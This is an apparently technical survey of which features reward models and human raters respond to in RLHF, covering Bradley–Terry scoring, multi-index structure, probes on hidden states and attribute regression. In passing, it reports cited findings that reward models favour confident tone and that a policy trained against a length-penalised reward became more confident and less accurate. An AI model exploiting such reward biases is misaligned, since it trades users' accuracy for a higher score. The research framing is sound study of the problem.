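# Which input features reward models and human raters respond to, and how to recover their low-dimensional structure

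## Reward models, human ratings and what low-dimensional structure means

A reward model takes a text, or a record of behaviour, and returns one number meant to predict how much people would like it. Most are neural networks. Chatbot developers use them in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides RLHF into three steps: train a language model that can follow instructions, collect people's preferences and train a reward model on them, then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. The last step uses the reward model's scores in place of human ratings because people could not rate every answer that the training produces.

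Two answers to the same question differ in many ways, and a neural network represents each answer with thousands of numbers. A reward model's score may still depend mainly on a few of those numbers, or on a few combinations of them, and the same may be true of a human rater's choices. Statisticians have worked for decades on methods for finding such combinations from data, but these methods rely on assumptions that a neural network may not meet.

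### How choices become scores

A preference dataset is a list of comparisons, each containing a prompt, the response a rater preferred and the response the rater rejected. NVIDIA documented one such dataset in detail in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). The two responses to each prompt came from different language models, drawn from a pool of 17. Three to five people compared each pair on a six-step scale, from "much better" for one response to "much better" for the other, with a seventh option for pairs in which neither response was valid. More than 6,400 people took part, producing 40,476 compared pairs.

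Wang and colleagues dropped every pair that any rater had marked invalid, kept the three closest ratings for each remaining pair, and discarded pairs where those three differed by more than two points. They report a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.89 (1 is perfect agreement) for the filtered data, which overstates how far raters agreed before filtering. *TaP* (2025) reports that human annotators agreed on nearly 80% of 300 randomly sampled pairs.

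To turn choices into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model. It makes the probability of preferring response A to response B depend on the gap between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

A gap of 0 gives 50%, and a gap of 1.8 gives about 86%. Zermelo introduced the formula in 1929, and Bradley and Terry formalised it in 1952 (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026, *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*).

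The network itself is typically a language model whose output layer developers have replaced with a "scalar head", a layer that produces a single number; Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, describe this standard design. The head usually works from the hidden state (the vector of internal activations) at the last token of the response, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). In training, the network scores both responses of a pair, and the loss for that pair is

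−log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)).

If the preferred response scores 1.8 higher than the other, the loss is 0.15. If the rater had picked the other response, the loss would be 1.95. The steepness of the loss equals the probability that the model gave to the choice the rater did not make, which is 0.14 in the first case and 0.86 in the second. Pairs that the model already orders correctly by a wide margin therefore hardly change the model during training.

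The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Adding 5 to every score changes no probability, so comparisons determine the scores only up to a constant. For reward models, this constant can differ for each prompt without changing any predicted choice, because raters compare responses to the same prompt. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) builds on this point. A trained model may score every answer about cooking higher than every answer about law, even though no rater compared answers across the two topics. Someone who studies raw scores across prompts can find a strong effect of this kind that provides no information about raters' preferences.

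The formula also imposes a consistent ranking. If raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce their choices. Fang and colleagues list such cycles among the model's limits. We can still ask which features the probability of a choice depends on, even though no reward function can produce those probabilities.

### Why it matters what a score depends on

Raters may reward a confident tone even when the answer is wrong, and a reward model trained on their preference labels can learn to do the same. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) examined five reward models, most of them near the top of a public leaderboard. When the correct answer opened with an expression of uncertainty, the models' accuracy in choosing it over a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average. The models differed on length. An older one favoured wordy solutions to school mathematics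 problems. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data to prevent this, penalised wordy solutions so heavily that a concise wrong answer could score higher than a long correct one.

Ordinary test accuracy can hide a reward model's reliance on style. If longer answers are usually better, a model that only measures length will get most pairs right. *BiasReducer* (2026) therefore includes test pairs in which the human rater preferred the shorter response, even though the other was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting.

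Knowing about one such attribute is often not enough. Lamparth and colleagues subtracted a length penalty from a reward model's score and trained a small language model against the result. The answers became shorter, but they also became more confident in tone, and the model got fewer open-ended factual questions right. Neither of these side effects appeared in training without the penalty. The experiment covered one pairing of language model and reward model, with four training runs per setting. The results fit a simple explanation, which is that the score also rewarded confidence, so training increased confidence once longer answers no longer raised the score. An analyst would want to know everything that affects the score before correcting for any one attribute.

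A score can still reasonably take style into account. Lambert describes preference training as largely a matter of style and of tastes that are hard to quantify, and a reader's wish for a short answer is a real preference.

### Attributes, directions and ridge functions

An attribute is a named property of a response. Lamparth and colleagues define it formally as a function that assigns a number to each prompt-response pair. Some attributes can be measured by counting. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) uses the number of characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold markers, and the share of the response's tokens that also occur in the query. Others, such as hedging or deference to the user, need a person or another model to judge them.

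Suppose a vector x holds d such numbers. The entries could also be the coordinates of a hidden state, which have no names. A direction is a list of weights w, and the value of a response along it is the weighted sum w'x = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d. A direction with all its weight on one entry corresponds to that attribute alone. Most directions mix many entries and don't correspond to any ordinary word.

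The hypothesis of low-dimensional structure is that the reward changes only along a few directions:

r(x) = g(W'x),

where the k columns of W are directions, k is much smaller than d, and g may be any function of k numbers. Mathematicians call this a ridge function. Statisticians speak of a single-index model when k is 1 and of a multi-index model when it is larger, and they call g the link function. Seshadri, Yuchi and Parks (2018), in *Dimension Reduction via Gaussian Ridge Functions*, give a small case: y = log(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) has three inputs but only one direction, with equal weight on each. Plotted against x₁ alone, the values of y scatter. Plotted against the sum, they fall on a single curve. And if one moves x at right angles to every column of W, the output stays exactly where it was.

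The relevant subspace is the set of all linear combinations of the columns of W, where W has as few columns as possible. Otherwise one could add a useless column and let g ignore it, so *Survey on algorithms for multi-index models* (Bruna and Hsu, 2025) uses the smallest k for which the formula holds. This smallest subspace is unique under fairly mild conditions, such as when the possible inputs fill an open convex region. When they don't, it may not be unique. For example, if two input features are always equal, a reward that depends on one can be written equally well as depending on the other, so there is no fact about which one matters.

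The definition also applies to a human rater, with the probability of a choice in place of the reward. For a neural network, we can probably expect at most approximate equality, r(x) ≈ g(W'x), which Seshadri and colleagues call a ridge approximation.

### A running example

A small artificial reward makes these definitions concrete. Let every response have ten features, x₁ to x₁₀, independent of one another and each with a standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1). Let the reward be

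r = x₁ − x₂².

Here x₁ is accuracy and x₂ is the response's length minus an ideal length, so it is negative if the response is too short and positive if it is too long. The other eight features, which might include politeness or the number of headings, have no effect.

The reward depends on two directions, the x₁ and x₂ axes, through the link function g(u₁, u₂) = u₁ − u₂². One direction is not enough because the gradient's direction varies between responses. The reward's slope along x₁ is always 1, but its slope along x₂ is −2x₂, so the gradients together span a plane.

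If response A has x₁ = 1.0 and x₂ = 0.5, and response B has x₁ = 1.2 and x₂ = 1.5, their rewards are 0.75 and −1.05 respectively. B is more accurate but far too long, so under the Bradley–Terry model a rater prefers A with a probability of 86%.

Because the reward is not linear, the choice does not depend only on the response difference, the features of A minus those of B. If two responses have x₂ values of 0.5 and −0.5 and are otherwise alike, their rewards are equal. If the values are instead 1.5 and 0.5, the difference is the same, but the rewards differ by 2 and raters choose the response nearer the ideal length 88% of the time.

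The example is easier to analyze than real data. Its features are independent, whereas attributes of real responses are correlated. Lamparth and colleagues, for example, found that length and sycophancy were coupled in language model outputs. Inverse regression also relies on a linearity condition, which independent normal features satisfy but real features may not.

### Why only the subspace can be found

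Turn the two relevant axes of the example by 45 degrees. The new coordinates are u = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and v = (x₁ − x₂)/√2, and in terms of them

r = (u + v)/√2 − (u − v)²/2.

This is the same function, and it gives every response the same score as before. No quantity of scores or choices can therefore favour the pair (x₁, x₂) over the pair (u, v). The general argument takes one line. For any orthogonal matrix Q (one for which QQ' is the identity, such as a rotation),

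g(W'x) = g(QQ'W'x) = h((WQ)'x), with h(t) = g(Qt).

W and WQ have different columns but span the same subspace, so the function determines only the subspace. *Supporting Evidence for the Adaptive Feature Program across Diverse Models* (2025) notes that a single direction of unit length is determined only up to sign, because w and −w work equally well.

An analyst who concludes that "the reward depends on accuracy and length" is therefore relying on their own preference as well as the evidence. They may prefer axes that have names. They may also prefer a simple link function, because the reward splits into one term for x₁ and one for x₂ in the original axes but includes a product of u and v in the rotated ones. Both are reasonable grounds for choosing the original axes.

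*Statistical-Computational Trade-offs in Learning Multi-Index Models via Harmonic Analysis* (2026) divides the work into two steps. The first is to recover the subspace, which is a high-dimensional problem, and the second is to estimate g on that subspace. With two relevant directions, the second step amounts to fitting a surface over a plane.

### Directions, attributes and parameters

Researchers call a reward low-dimensional in three senses that are easy to confuse. It may vary along few directions of its input. It may involve few named attributes. Or its developers may have trained it by adjusting few parameters. These counts can differ widely for the same function:

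| Reward | Directions | Attributes | Free parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁x₁ + … + w₁₀x₁₀ | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| a·x₁ − b·x₂² | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| z·(x₁² + … + x₁₀²) | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| a neural network that receives only x₁ | 1 | 1 | thousands |

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which studies whether people like chatbot answers that draw on stored facts about them, provides a real example of the kind of model in the top row. The model compares two responses on twelve attributes and predicts the choice from a weighted sum of the twelve comparisons, so it has a single direction despite using twelve attributes.

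PreferenceEKF, a method for learning a reward from as few questions as possible, is an example of low-dimensional structure in the sense of few parameters. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) write a network's full parameter vector as θ = Az + θ*, where A and θ* stay fixed and only z, a list of 200 numbers, changes as answers arrive. The network has two hidden layers of 64 units, so these 200 numbers control more than 4,000 weights. It therefore takes little computation to track how uncertain the reward still is and use that uncertainty to pick the next question. But each value of z specifies a reward function, not a response, and that function may depend on every feature of its input.

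### What one can ask of a model and of a person

An analyst can submit any input to a reward model, including artificial ones that no user would write, and gets the same score for the same input each time. If the weights are open, the analyst can also read the hidden states, compute the gradient of the score with respect to the input vector, and average the gradient's outer products into a gradient matrix. Fein and colleagues delete directions from the final hidden state before the head computes the score, while Zhang and colleagues use a sparse autoencoder to rewrite hidden states as a few active features from a large learned dictionary. Seshadri and colleagues use the term "approximation" for this kind of problem, in which the function is deterministic and the analyst chooses where to evaluate it. They contrast it with regression, in which the analyst receives noisy input–output pairs from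 an unknown distribution, and records of human choices fit that second description.

Human raters give only a small number of choices, and each choice carries at most one bit of information, as Zhou and Biyik point out. Their experiments, most of which use simulated raters, generally allow 60 questions per task. If the true reward gap between two responses is 0.5, a Bradley–Terry rater picks the better one 62% of the time. Estimating that percentage to within five points takes roughly 380 independent answers, whereas a reward model gives the gap after two evaluations.

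People also don't supply 380 independent answers, and they don't reliably give the same answer twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days and chose the same side in 51 of 75 cases. They did so in 34 of the 46 cases where they had first called one response much better, but in only 17 of the 29 where they had called it slightly better, which is hard to distinguish from chance. With so few people, the gap between strong and slight preferences could also be due to chance, but it is harder to dismiss the fact that about a third of all choices changed.

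Researchers disagree about how to interpret this instability. The usual view treats it as noise that the Bradley–Terry formula already allows for, so someone who picks A in 75% of contexts weakly prefers A. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, accept this interpretation for many cases but argue that some answers reflect no preference at all, and that others vary with wording or order of presentation, which a reward model should not learn. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. The average ratings moved by 13 points on a 100-point scale, whereas one would expect them to move very little if the inconsistency were pure noise, spread evenly in both directions.

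Analysing a reward model instead of people does not reliably get around these limits, because findings about the model may not hold for people. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, existing reward models trained on other people's choices predicted the participants' preferences with a mean accuracy of 58.8%, close to the accuracy of always guessing the more common answer. The models also favoured personalised responses substantially more often than the participants did.

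With either source, someone must first choose which numbers make up x, and the number of relevant directions depends on that choice. If the data for the running example recorded the squared departure from ideal length, s = x₂², instead of x₂, every response would keep its score, but the reward would be x₁ − s, which is linear and has one relevant direction rather than two.

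## Choosing the inputs to analyse

To represent real text as numbers, an analyst can have people or a language model score named attributes, use a separate model to convert the text into a vector, or read the reward model's hidden states at some layer. Later steps in the analysis cannot recover any property of the text that these numbers leave out.

### Named attributes

Analysing named attributes produces results that can be stated in words, and it works equally well for a reward model's scores and for people's choices. There are also few such attributes, which matters because each human choice carries so little information.

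However, an attribute's name doesn't fully determine its rating. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes ArmoRM, a reward model built from 19 kinds of rating in eight datasets. Two of the datasets include helpfulness ratings, which came from 200 annotators in the United States for HelpSteer and from GPT-4, using a different rubric, for UltraFeedback. Wang and colleagues therefore kept the two as separate attributes. They also found that most of their 19 attributes correlated strongly with verbosity, so an analyst who uses such ratings may be measuring length several times under different names.

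Some ratings are too close to the preference itself to be useful inputs. ArmoRM's list, for example, includes an "overall score" and an "overall quality", and finding that the reward depends on overall quality would tell us almost nothing.

The larger problem is that the analyst must guess the list of attributes in advance. Suppose the analyst is studying r = x₁ − x₂² and scores accuracy and politeness but forgets length, x₂. The variance of the reward is 3, of which x₁ contributes 1 and x₂² contributes 2, so no function of the chosen attributes can explain more than a third of it. In this case, the analyst can at least see from the poor fit that something is missing. If length had correlated with politeness, some of its effect would have been attributed to politeness.

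### Embeddings from a separate model

An embedding model converts a text into a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Developers usually train it so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. An analyst who uses these vectors as inputs doesn't have to guess which attributes matter and doesn't need access to the reward model's weights. The analyst can also use the same vectors for several reward models and for human raters, and so compare them.

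But an embedding's coordinates have no names, so someone has to work out what a relevant direction means by reading responses at its two ends or by rewriting the vectors with a sparse autoencoder. The reward is also not strictly a function of the embedding. A correct calculation and the same calculation with one wrong digit may have almost identical embeddings, but a good reward model should score them very differently. Any method applied to the embedding will treat that difference as noise.

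Embeddings also tend to vary mostly with subject matter. Two responses to the same prompt usually share a subject, so subtracting one embedding from the other removes much of this variation.

### Hidden states and the linear head

The reward model's own hidden states avoid the problem of missing information, at least at the last layer. A standard language reward model computes

r = w'h,

where h is the final hidden state at the last token and w holds the weights of the scalar head. (Some designs add a constant.) In Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight reward model, h has 4,096 coordinates. The reward depends on exactly one direction among them, which is w.

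This would be true of any model with such a head, even one trained on random labels, so it is not evidence that human preferences are simple. A response's position along w is just its score, so recovering this direction recovers the score but doesn't show which properties of the text affect it.

In the running example, a network could compute its reward by setting h = (x₁, x₂²) and w = (1, −1). A response with x₁ = 1.0 and x₂ = 0.5 then gets 0.75, and so does a response with x₁ = 0.75 and exactly the ideal length (x₂ = 0). The two have the same position along w, although the first is more accurate and the second has a better length. The two directions the analyst wanted to find are in the map from x to h, which the last layer does not show.

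Going back even one step changes the count drastically. Models built on Llama divide the hidden state by its own root-mean-square size just before the head. If z is the state before this step, the reward is

r = √d · v'z / ‖z‖,

where d is the number of coordinates and v combines w with the normalisation's fixed weights. Adding almost anything to z changes its length ‖z‖ and so changes the reward, even if the addition is at right angles to v. Strictly speaking, the reward now depends on all 4,096 directions. If ‖z‖ varies little between responses, one direction is still nearly enough, which is a good reason to ask for approximate rather than exact low-dimensional structure.

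The last token's state at an earlier layer, such as layer 10, does not determine the reward, because later attention layers still bring it information from other tokens. The full input at that layer is the set of states at every token. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) measured how late the preference appears by projecting the last token's state at each layer onto w, for about 695 compared pairs from the benchmark RewardBench. In the Skywork model, the gap between the preferred and the rejected response reached half of its final size about 90% of the way through the network. In ArmoRM this happened at between 64% and 78% of the depth, depending on the kind of pair, and varied much more from pair to pair. The measurement assumes that earlier layers represent preference along the same direction as the last layer. If they represent it along another direction, it forms earlier than these figures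 suggest.

ArmoRM's head is also more complex than w'h. It combines 19 linear heads, one per attribute, using coefficients that a small network computes from the prompt. For a single prompt these coefficients are fixed, so the reward is linear in the response's final state and depends on only one direction of it. This direction varies across prompts but stays within the span of the heads' weight vectors, so at most 19 directions of that state matter.

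| Input | Relevant directions |
|---|---|
| Running example: x₁ and x₂ | 2 |
| Running example: x₁ and x₂² | 1 |
| Final hidden state, standard linear head | 1 |
| The same state before normalisation | all of them, though one may nearly suffice |
| ArmoRM's final state, one prompt | 1 |
| ArmoRM's final state, many prompts | at most 19 |

The claim that a reward model "uses k dimensions" means little unless we know which input it refers to. The last hidden state contains everything the reward depends on, but the answer is trivial because the reward is usually a linear function of that state. The reward is a nonlinear function of earlier hidden states and of the text itself. This function is worth analysing but much harder to analyse. Analysing hidden states also requires open weights, and their individual coordinates do not correspond across models.

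### What probes find in the hidden state

Linking a hidden state to named attributes makes it more informative. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier that predicts an attribute from the state while the reward model's weights stay fixed. *Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces MRMBench, a benchmark of six probing tasks covering harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Each task has roughly 10,000 to 15,000 labelled responses for training the probe and about 1,000 for testing it. The probe is linear and takes the final hidden state as input. Each task has an easy version with two classes, such as harmful and harmless, and a hard version with three.

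On the easy version, probes on GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B, one of the better reward models, averaged 79.6%, compared with 75.2% for probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the chat model it was built from. The largest gain was on harmlessness, from 80.4% to 90.9%, and the other five tasks improved by between 2 and 5 points. Huo and colleagues say in their main text that such baselines were trained on preference data, but in their appendix they say the baselines were not. If the appendix is right, most of what the probes read was already in the chat model before reward training.

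Some of the scores probably reflect no information. In the complexity task, 87% of the training responses belong to the "basic" class, and 11 of the 35 models scored exactly 90.9% on the test. A probe that always answered "basic" would get this score if 90.9% of the test responses were basic. Three unrelated models also scored exactly 54.5% on harmlessness. Anyone who uses probes should report the accuracy of a constant guess next to the probe's accuracy.

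Huo and colleagues also compared layers in two reward models and got the best results from the top layer. This fits with probing the final state, even though the reward itself is trivial to recover from it.

Their second method, inference-time probing, is meant to show which attributes a particular reward relies on. For each attribute, they group labelled responses by hidden state and compute the centre of each group. They then measure the distance from a new response's hidden state to each centre, and interpret a small distance as reliance on that attribute. For example, a question about making a pipe bomb was close to the harmlessness centres.

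This interpretation is hard to accept, because the distance does not involve w. Moving h at right angles to w changes the distances but not the reward. The distance measures whether a response resembles the labelled ones, which is useful for filtering responses during training. When Huo and colleagues trained a language model by reinforcement learning and discarded responses far from every centre, it won 62.5% of comparisons against its starting point, compared with about 57% under ordinary training and 54% when they discarded the same number at random. A reward model may be less reliable on unfamiliar responses, which would explain the gain regardless of which attributes the score relied on.

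### ArmoRM's nineteen heads

ArmoRM looks like the easiest case because its developers named the heads in advance, although some of the heads' scores are strongly correlated. In an informal, unreviewed audit from 2026, one analyst ran 1,600 responses through the model and found that 25 of the 171 pairs of heads had a rank correlation above 0.7 in absolute value. The average was 0.45. The audit uses names such as "engagement" and "depth" that aren't among the 19 attributes Wang and colleagues list for ArmoRM, so only results that don't depend on which head is which seem safe to rely on.

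The analyst also found that the heads' weight vectors were close to orthogonal, which may seem to conflict with the correlations. It doesn't. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states, the covariance of two heads' scores is

Cov(w₁'h, w₂'h) = w₁'Σw₂.

Suppose w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0, 1), which are orthogonal. If the two coordinates of h have a correlation of 0.8, the scores w₁·h and w₂·h do too. The angle between two directions is enough to tell whether their scores must move together, but we need the data to tell whether they actually do.

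The audit's test of linear separability requires similar care to interpret. The analyst trained probes to predict whether each head's score was above its median, and the probes were right 74% to 92% of the time. Each head's score is a linear function of the hidden state by construction, so a linear rule on the full state could get every case right. The probes made errors because the analyst had first reduced the state's 4,096 coordinates to 50 principal components (the directions along which the states vary most), which kept about 80% of the variance.

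Some reduction in dimension was necessary because, with 1,600 responses and 4,096 coordinates, a linear classifier can generally fit any labels, including random ones. But principal components are ranked by how much the inputs vary along them, regardless of the reward. If w lay along the sixtieth component, keeping only the first 50 would discard everything the score depends on.

### Decodable and used

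A probe can show that a property is decodable from the hidden state, but not that the reward depends on it. Suppose the hidden state is h = (x₁, x₂², x₃), where x₃ is politeness, and the reward is w·h with w = (1, −1, 0). A probe can recover politeness perfectly from the third coordinate, but changing x₃ never changes the reward.

Real networks probably contain a lot of information of this kind. Wang and colleagues built ArmoRM on the frozen layers of an earlier reward model with a standard head, so both models compute the same hidden states. The earlier model scored 83.6 on RewardBench and ArmoRM scored 89.0. ArmoRM's new parts benefited from extra rating data, but they could only use information already in the hidden states, so the old head had left some of it unused or used it badly.

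One can also compare an attribute's direction with w. Nadaf used contrasting pairs of responses to estimate directions for six attributes in the Skywork model, and found cosines with w between 0.25 and 0.34. These are large in 4,096 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. But the directions for confidence and hedging, which are near opposites, both had positive cosines with w. The six directions may therefore share a component that has little to do with the attributes they are named for.

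Nadaf then added each direction to the model's hidden state in varying amounts and found that the reward rose linearly. Near the end of the network, this is weak causal evidence because it follows from the formula. Adding αv to the state that the head reads changes the reward by αw'v, whatever v means. The reported slopes are all between 2.8 and 3.0 times the corresponding cosines, as one would expect if the experiment had mostly measured the cosine again.

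Each layer adds something to the final state, and multiplying each addition by w gives its contribution to the score. Nadaf also compared these contributions with the change in reward when he swapped a component's activations between the preferred and rejected responses. For one Skywork pair, a component in the last layer made the largest contribution, 5.6 points, yet swapping it had almost no effect. Swapping a component in the first layer moved the reward by 30 points. Over three pairs, the rank correlation between contribution and effect averaged −0.26 in Skywork and −0.03 in ArmoRM. Three pairs is a very small sample. The large first-layer effect also doesn't identify any attribute, because swapping a component there replaces much of the model's information about the input text. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a contribution to the final sum as a cause. To find out whether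 the reward depends on politeness, researchers have to change a response's politeness and see whether the score changes.

### Units and standardising

Rescaling a feature doesn't change any reward, but it can change which direction a method ranks first. In the running example, the average squared slopes are 1 for accuracy and 4 for length, so the leading direction of the gradient matrix is length. If length is recorded in units a quarter of the size, every value of x₂ becomes four times as large and the slope along length becomes a quarter of what it was. Its average square falls from 4 to 0.25, so accuracy becomes the leading direction.

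| | Original units | Length values multiplied by 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of accuracy, length | 1, 1 | 1, 16 |
| Leading principal component | none (a tie) | length |
| Average squared slope for accuracy, length | 1, 4 | 1, 0.25 |
| Leading direction of the gradient matrix | length | accuracy |

The same change of units has opposite effects on the two methods. Expressing a feature in larger numbers increases its variance, which gives it more weight in the first principal component, but reduces its slope per unit, which gives it less weight in the first direction of the gradient matrix. Accuracy and length both remain relevant whatever the units, so an analyst who keeps two directions loses nothing, but one who keeps only the first will drop accuracy or length, depending on the units.

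The usual remedy is to standardise each feature by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Each slope then gives the change in reward for a typical change in that feature. Putting every rating on a scale from 0 to 1, as Wang and colleagues did for ArmoRM, is a weaker remedy. It gives all the ratings the same possible range, but if most responses get nearly the same coherence rating, coherence will still have a small variance.

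A drawback of standardising is that it gives a feature that barely varies in the sample the same weight as one that varies a lot. With hidden states, the analyst must also multiply each entry of w by that coordinate's standard deviation so that w'h still reproduces the differences between scores.

### Which prompts and responses to sample

The standard deviation and the apparent shape of the reward both depend on the sample. If every sampled response is close to the ideal length, with x₂ having a standard deviation of 0.2, then x₂² has a variance of only 0.003 and the reward seems to depend on accuracy alone. If every response is far too long, with x₂ near 2, the reward is close to x₁ − 4x₂ plus a constant, so the analyst would report a single direction and conclude that shorter is always better. The sample must include both short and long responses for the analyst to see the curve.

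The choice of prompts also affects which features appear to matter. ArmoRM's weights depend on the prompt because safety should count for a lot when a request is dangerous and for little when it is about mathematics. In a sample of mathematics questions, the safety head would therefore look irrelevant.

In the 2026 audit, the analyst tested the same 19 ArmoRM heads on different datasets. To pass, a head had to give the higher score to the response people preferred in at least 65% of pairs, and meet other conditions. Only one head passed on 800 pairs from hh-rlhf, a dataset in which raters judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. On RewardBench, where many groups of pairs test a single ability, 17 passed. ArmoRM's developers had used RewardBench to evaluate their model, which may account for part of the difference, but 18 heads passed on a third dataset, HelpSteer2.

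It seems best to sample from the prompts and response-writing models that the conclusion is supposed to cover, and to repeat the analysis on a second sample. Even then, a language model trained against the reward may start producing responses unlike any in either sample.

### Attributes that move together

Longer answers tend to contain more list items. If the two attributes are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.9, the longer answer has fewer list items in only about 14% of pairs, and in many of those the differences are small. Nearly all the evidence about whether raters like length or lists comes from these pairs, so coefficients for such attributes can be unstable.

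In ArmoRM, Wang and colleagues subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from every other attribute, with each multiple chosen to make the attribute's rank correlation with verbosity zero on UltraFeedback. The correlation can return on other data. The subtraction also changes what the attributes mean, since "helpfulness" becomes helpfulness adjusted for length, and a thorough answer may be longer because it helps more. An analyst who can choose the pairs would do better to look for long answers without lists and short answers with them.

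## Fitting linear models to named attributes

When every response is rated on a list of attributes, regression is the simplest way to find out which attributes matter. The analyst fits a weighted sum of the attributes to people's choices or to a reward model's scores, and treats each weight as the effect of that attribute. This assumes that the reward is r = β'z, where z holds the attributes and β the weights, so only one direction in attribute space is relevant.

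### Regressing an expert's judgements on the cues

Psychologists applied this method to human experts decades before developers trained reward models. Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, discussed clinicians who diagnose patients from laboratory results, biographical data, psychological test scores and symptoms. If a clinician judges many patients and these cues are numerical, one can regress the judgements on the cues. Hoffman called the result paramorphic, meaning it may reproduce the judgements without describing how the clinician reaches them. Lewis Goldberg later fitted such models to clinicians who read personality-test profiles.

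Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, reported that a regression fitted to judges' own predictions forecast the real outcome better than the judges did. The usual explanation is that judges are inconsistent, while the regression applies the same weights every time. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, argued that even "improper" models, which use unoptimised weights such as equal ones, can beat expert intuition.

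A linear model can fit a rater's scores well even if the rater doesn't add up the attributes. Suppose a rater scores each response by the worse of its accuracy and clarity. If the two attributes are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, a linear model explains 73% of the variance in the scores. If their correlation is 0.6, it explains 92%. In both cases, the best linear model is the average of the two attributes minus a constant. This model wrongly predicts that making an accurate but unclear response more accurate would raise its score.

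Good prediction is also weak evidence that a model's weights are right. When accuracy and clarity have the same correlation of 0.6, their plain sum has a correlation of 0.99 with a sum that counts accuracy twice. Equal weights therefore work well for forecasting, even when a rater gives accuracy twice the weight of clarity.

Each cue must also have a monotonic relationship to the outcome, as in the research that Dawes describes, where researchers recoded cues if necessary. Length is not monotonically related to quality if responses can be both too short and too long.

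### From pairs of responses to coefficients

To analyse choices, the analyst rates both responses of each pair on every attribute, subtracts one list of ratings from the other, and fits a logistic regression:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(β'(z_A − z_B)).

This is the Bradley–Terry model with a linear reward. Anything the two responses share, such as the prompt, cancels in the subtraction. With a reward model, the analyst can instead fit r(A) − r(B) by ordinary linear regression. This needs far fewer pairs because it uses the size of the gap as well as its sign.

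A coefficient of 0.24 means that if two responses differ by one unit on an attribute and are equal on all the others, people choose the one with more of it 56% of the time. *Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment* (2025) reports a larger coefficient, 1.036 (standard error 0.09), for reasoning and nuance in a regression predicting which response would get a user's highest score. Raising that attribute by one unit therefore multiplies the odds of getting the highest score by about 2.8 (95% interval about 2.4 to 3.4). Comparing coefficients across attributes requires standardising the attributes first.

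With n pairs, the standard error of a choice coefficient is at least about 2/√(nv), where v is the variance of the difference in that attribute between the two responses. For a standardised attribute and two independent responses, v is 2. The standard error is then about 0.14 with 100 pairs, so an estimate of 0.24 has a 95% interval that includes zero. With 1,000 pairs, the standard error falls to about 0.045. These figures treat every pair as independent, which makes the intervals too narrow if the same rater or prompt appears many times. Long lists of attributes also need stricter tests, because about one out of 19 attributes with no effect will look significant at the 5% level.

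### The running example

A linear regression fitted to the running example's reward, r = x₁ − x₂², gives accuracy (x₁) a coefficient of 1 and every other feature, including length (x₂), a coefficient of zero. The coefficient for length is proportional to the covariance of x₂ with −x₂², which is −E[x₂³]. This average is zero because positive and negative values of x₂ are equally common.

The fitted model explains only one third of the variance, but an analyst who read only the coefficients would report that length doesn't matter. More data would make the analyst more confident in this mistake, because the interval for the length coefficient would narrow around zero.

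If the analyst fits choices rather than scores, length again gets a coefficient of zero, and the coefficient for accuracy is about 0.7 instead of 1, even though accuracy and length are unrelated. Length still affects the choices, but the model omits it, so its effect acts like extra noise and makes the choices look less sensitive to accuracy. As a result, two studies with different attribute lists can report different logistic coefficients for the same attribute even when people care about it equally in both.

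A plot reveals the problem if reward scores are available. The analyst subtracts the fitted values from the scores and plots what is left against each attribute in turn. Against length, the points fall on a parabola. Choices don't allow this plot because nobody observes a score for a single response, but the analyst can add the squared attribute to the list. With x₂² included, the regression recovers the coefficients 1 and −1 from either kind of data. Adding every square and product soon becomes expensive, though, since 19 attributes have 190 of them. (A linear fit does better if the reward is a curved function of just one direction. With normally distributed inputs it can then still point the right way, as the section on inverse regression explains.)

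### How correlated, missing and mislabelled attributes distort the fit

Real options differ in many ways at once, so each choice is consistent with many explanations. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who picks Brown University over Penn State. We assume that the student wanted small classes and a liberal arts education, but Brown also comes earlier in the alphabet, and under a standard preference model, that explanation is equally plausible.

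As an example of what can go wrong, suppose the reward equals accuracy and politeness has no effect, but the two attributes, both standardised, have a correlation of 0.6.

| What the analyst has | Coefficient for accuracy | Coefficient for politeness |
|---|---|---|
| Exact ratings of both | 1 | 0 |
| Exact ratings of politeness only | – | 0.6 |
| Exact politeness, accuracy with random errors | 0.56 | 0.26 |

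In the first row, the correlation does not bias either coefficient, but it makes both less certain. It multiplies each coefficient's variance by 1/(1 − R²), the variance inflation factor, where R² is the share of that attribute's variance that the other attributes predict. The factor is 1.6 at a correlation of 0.6 and 5.3 at 0.9.

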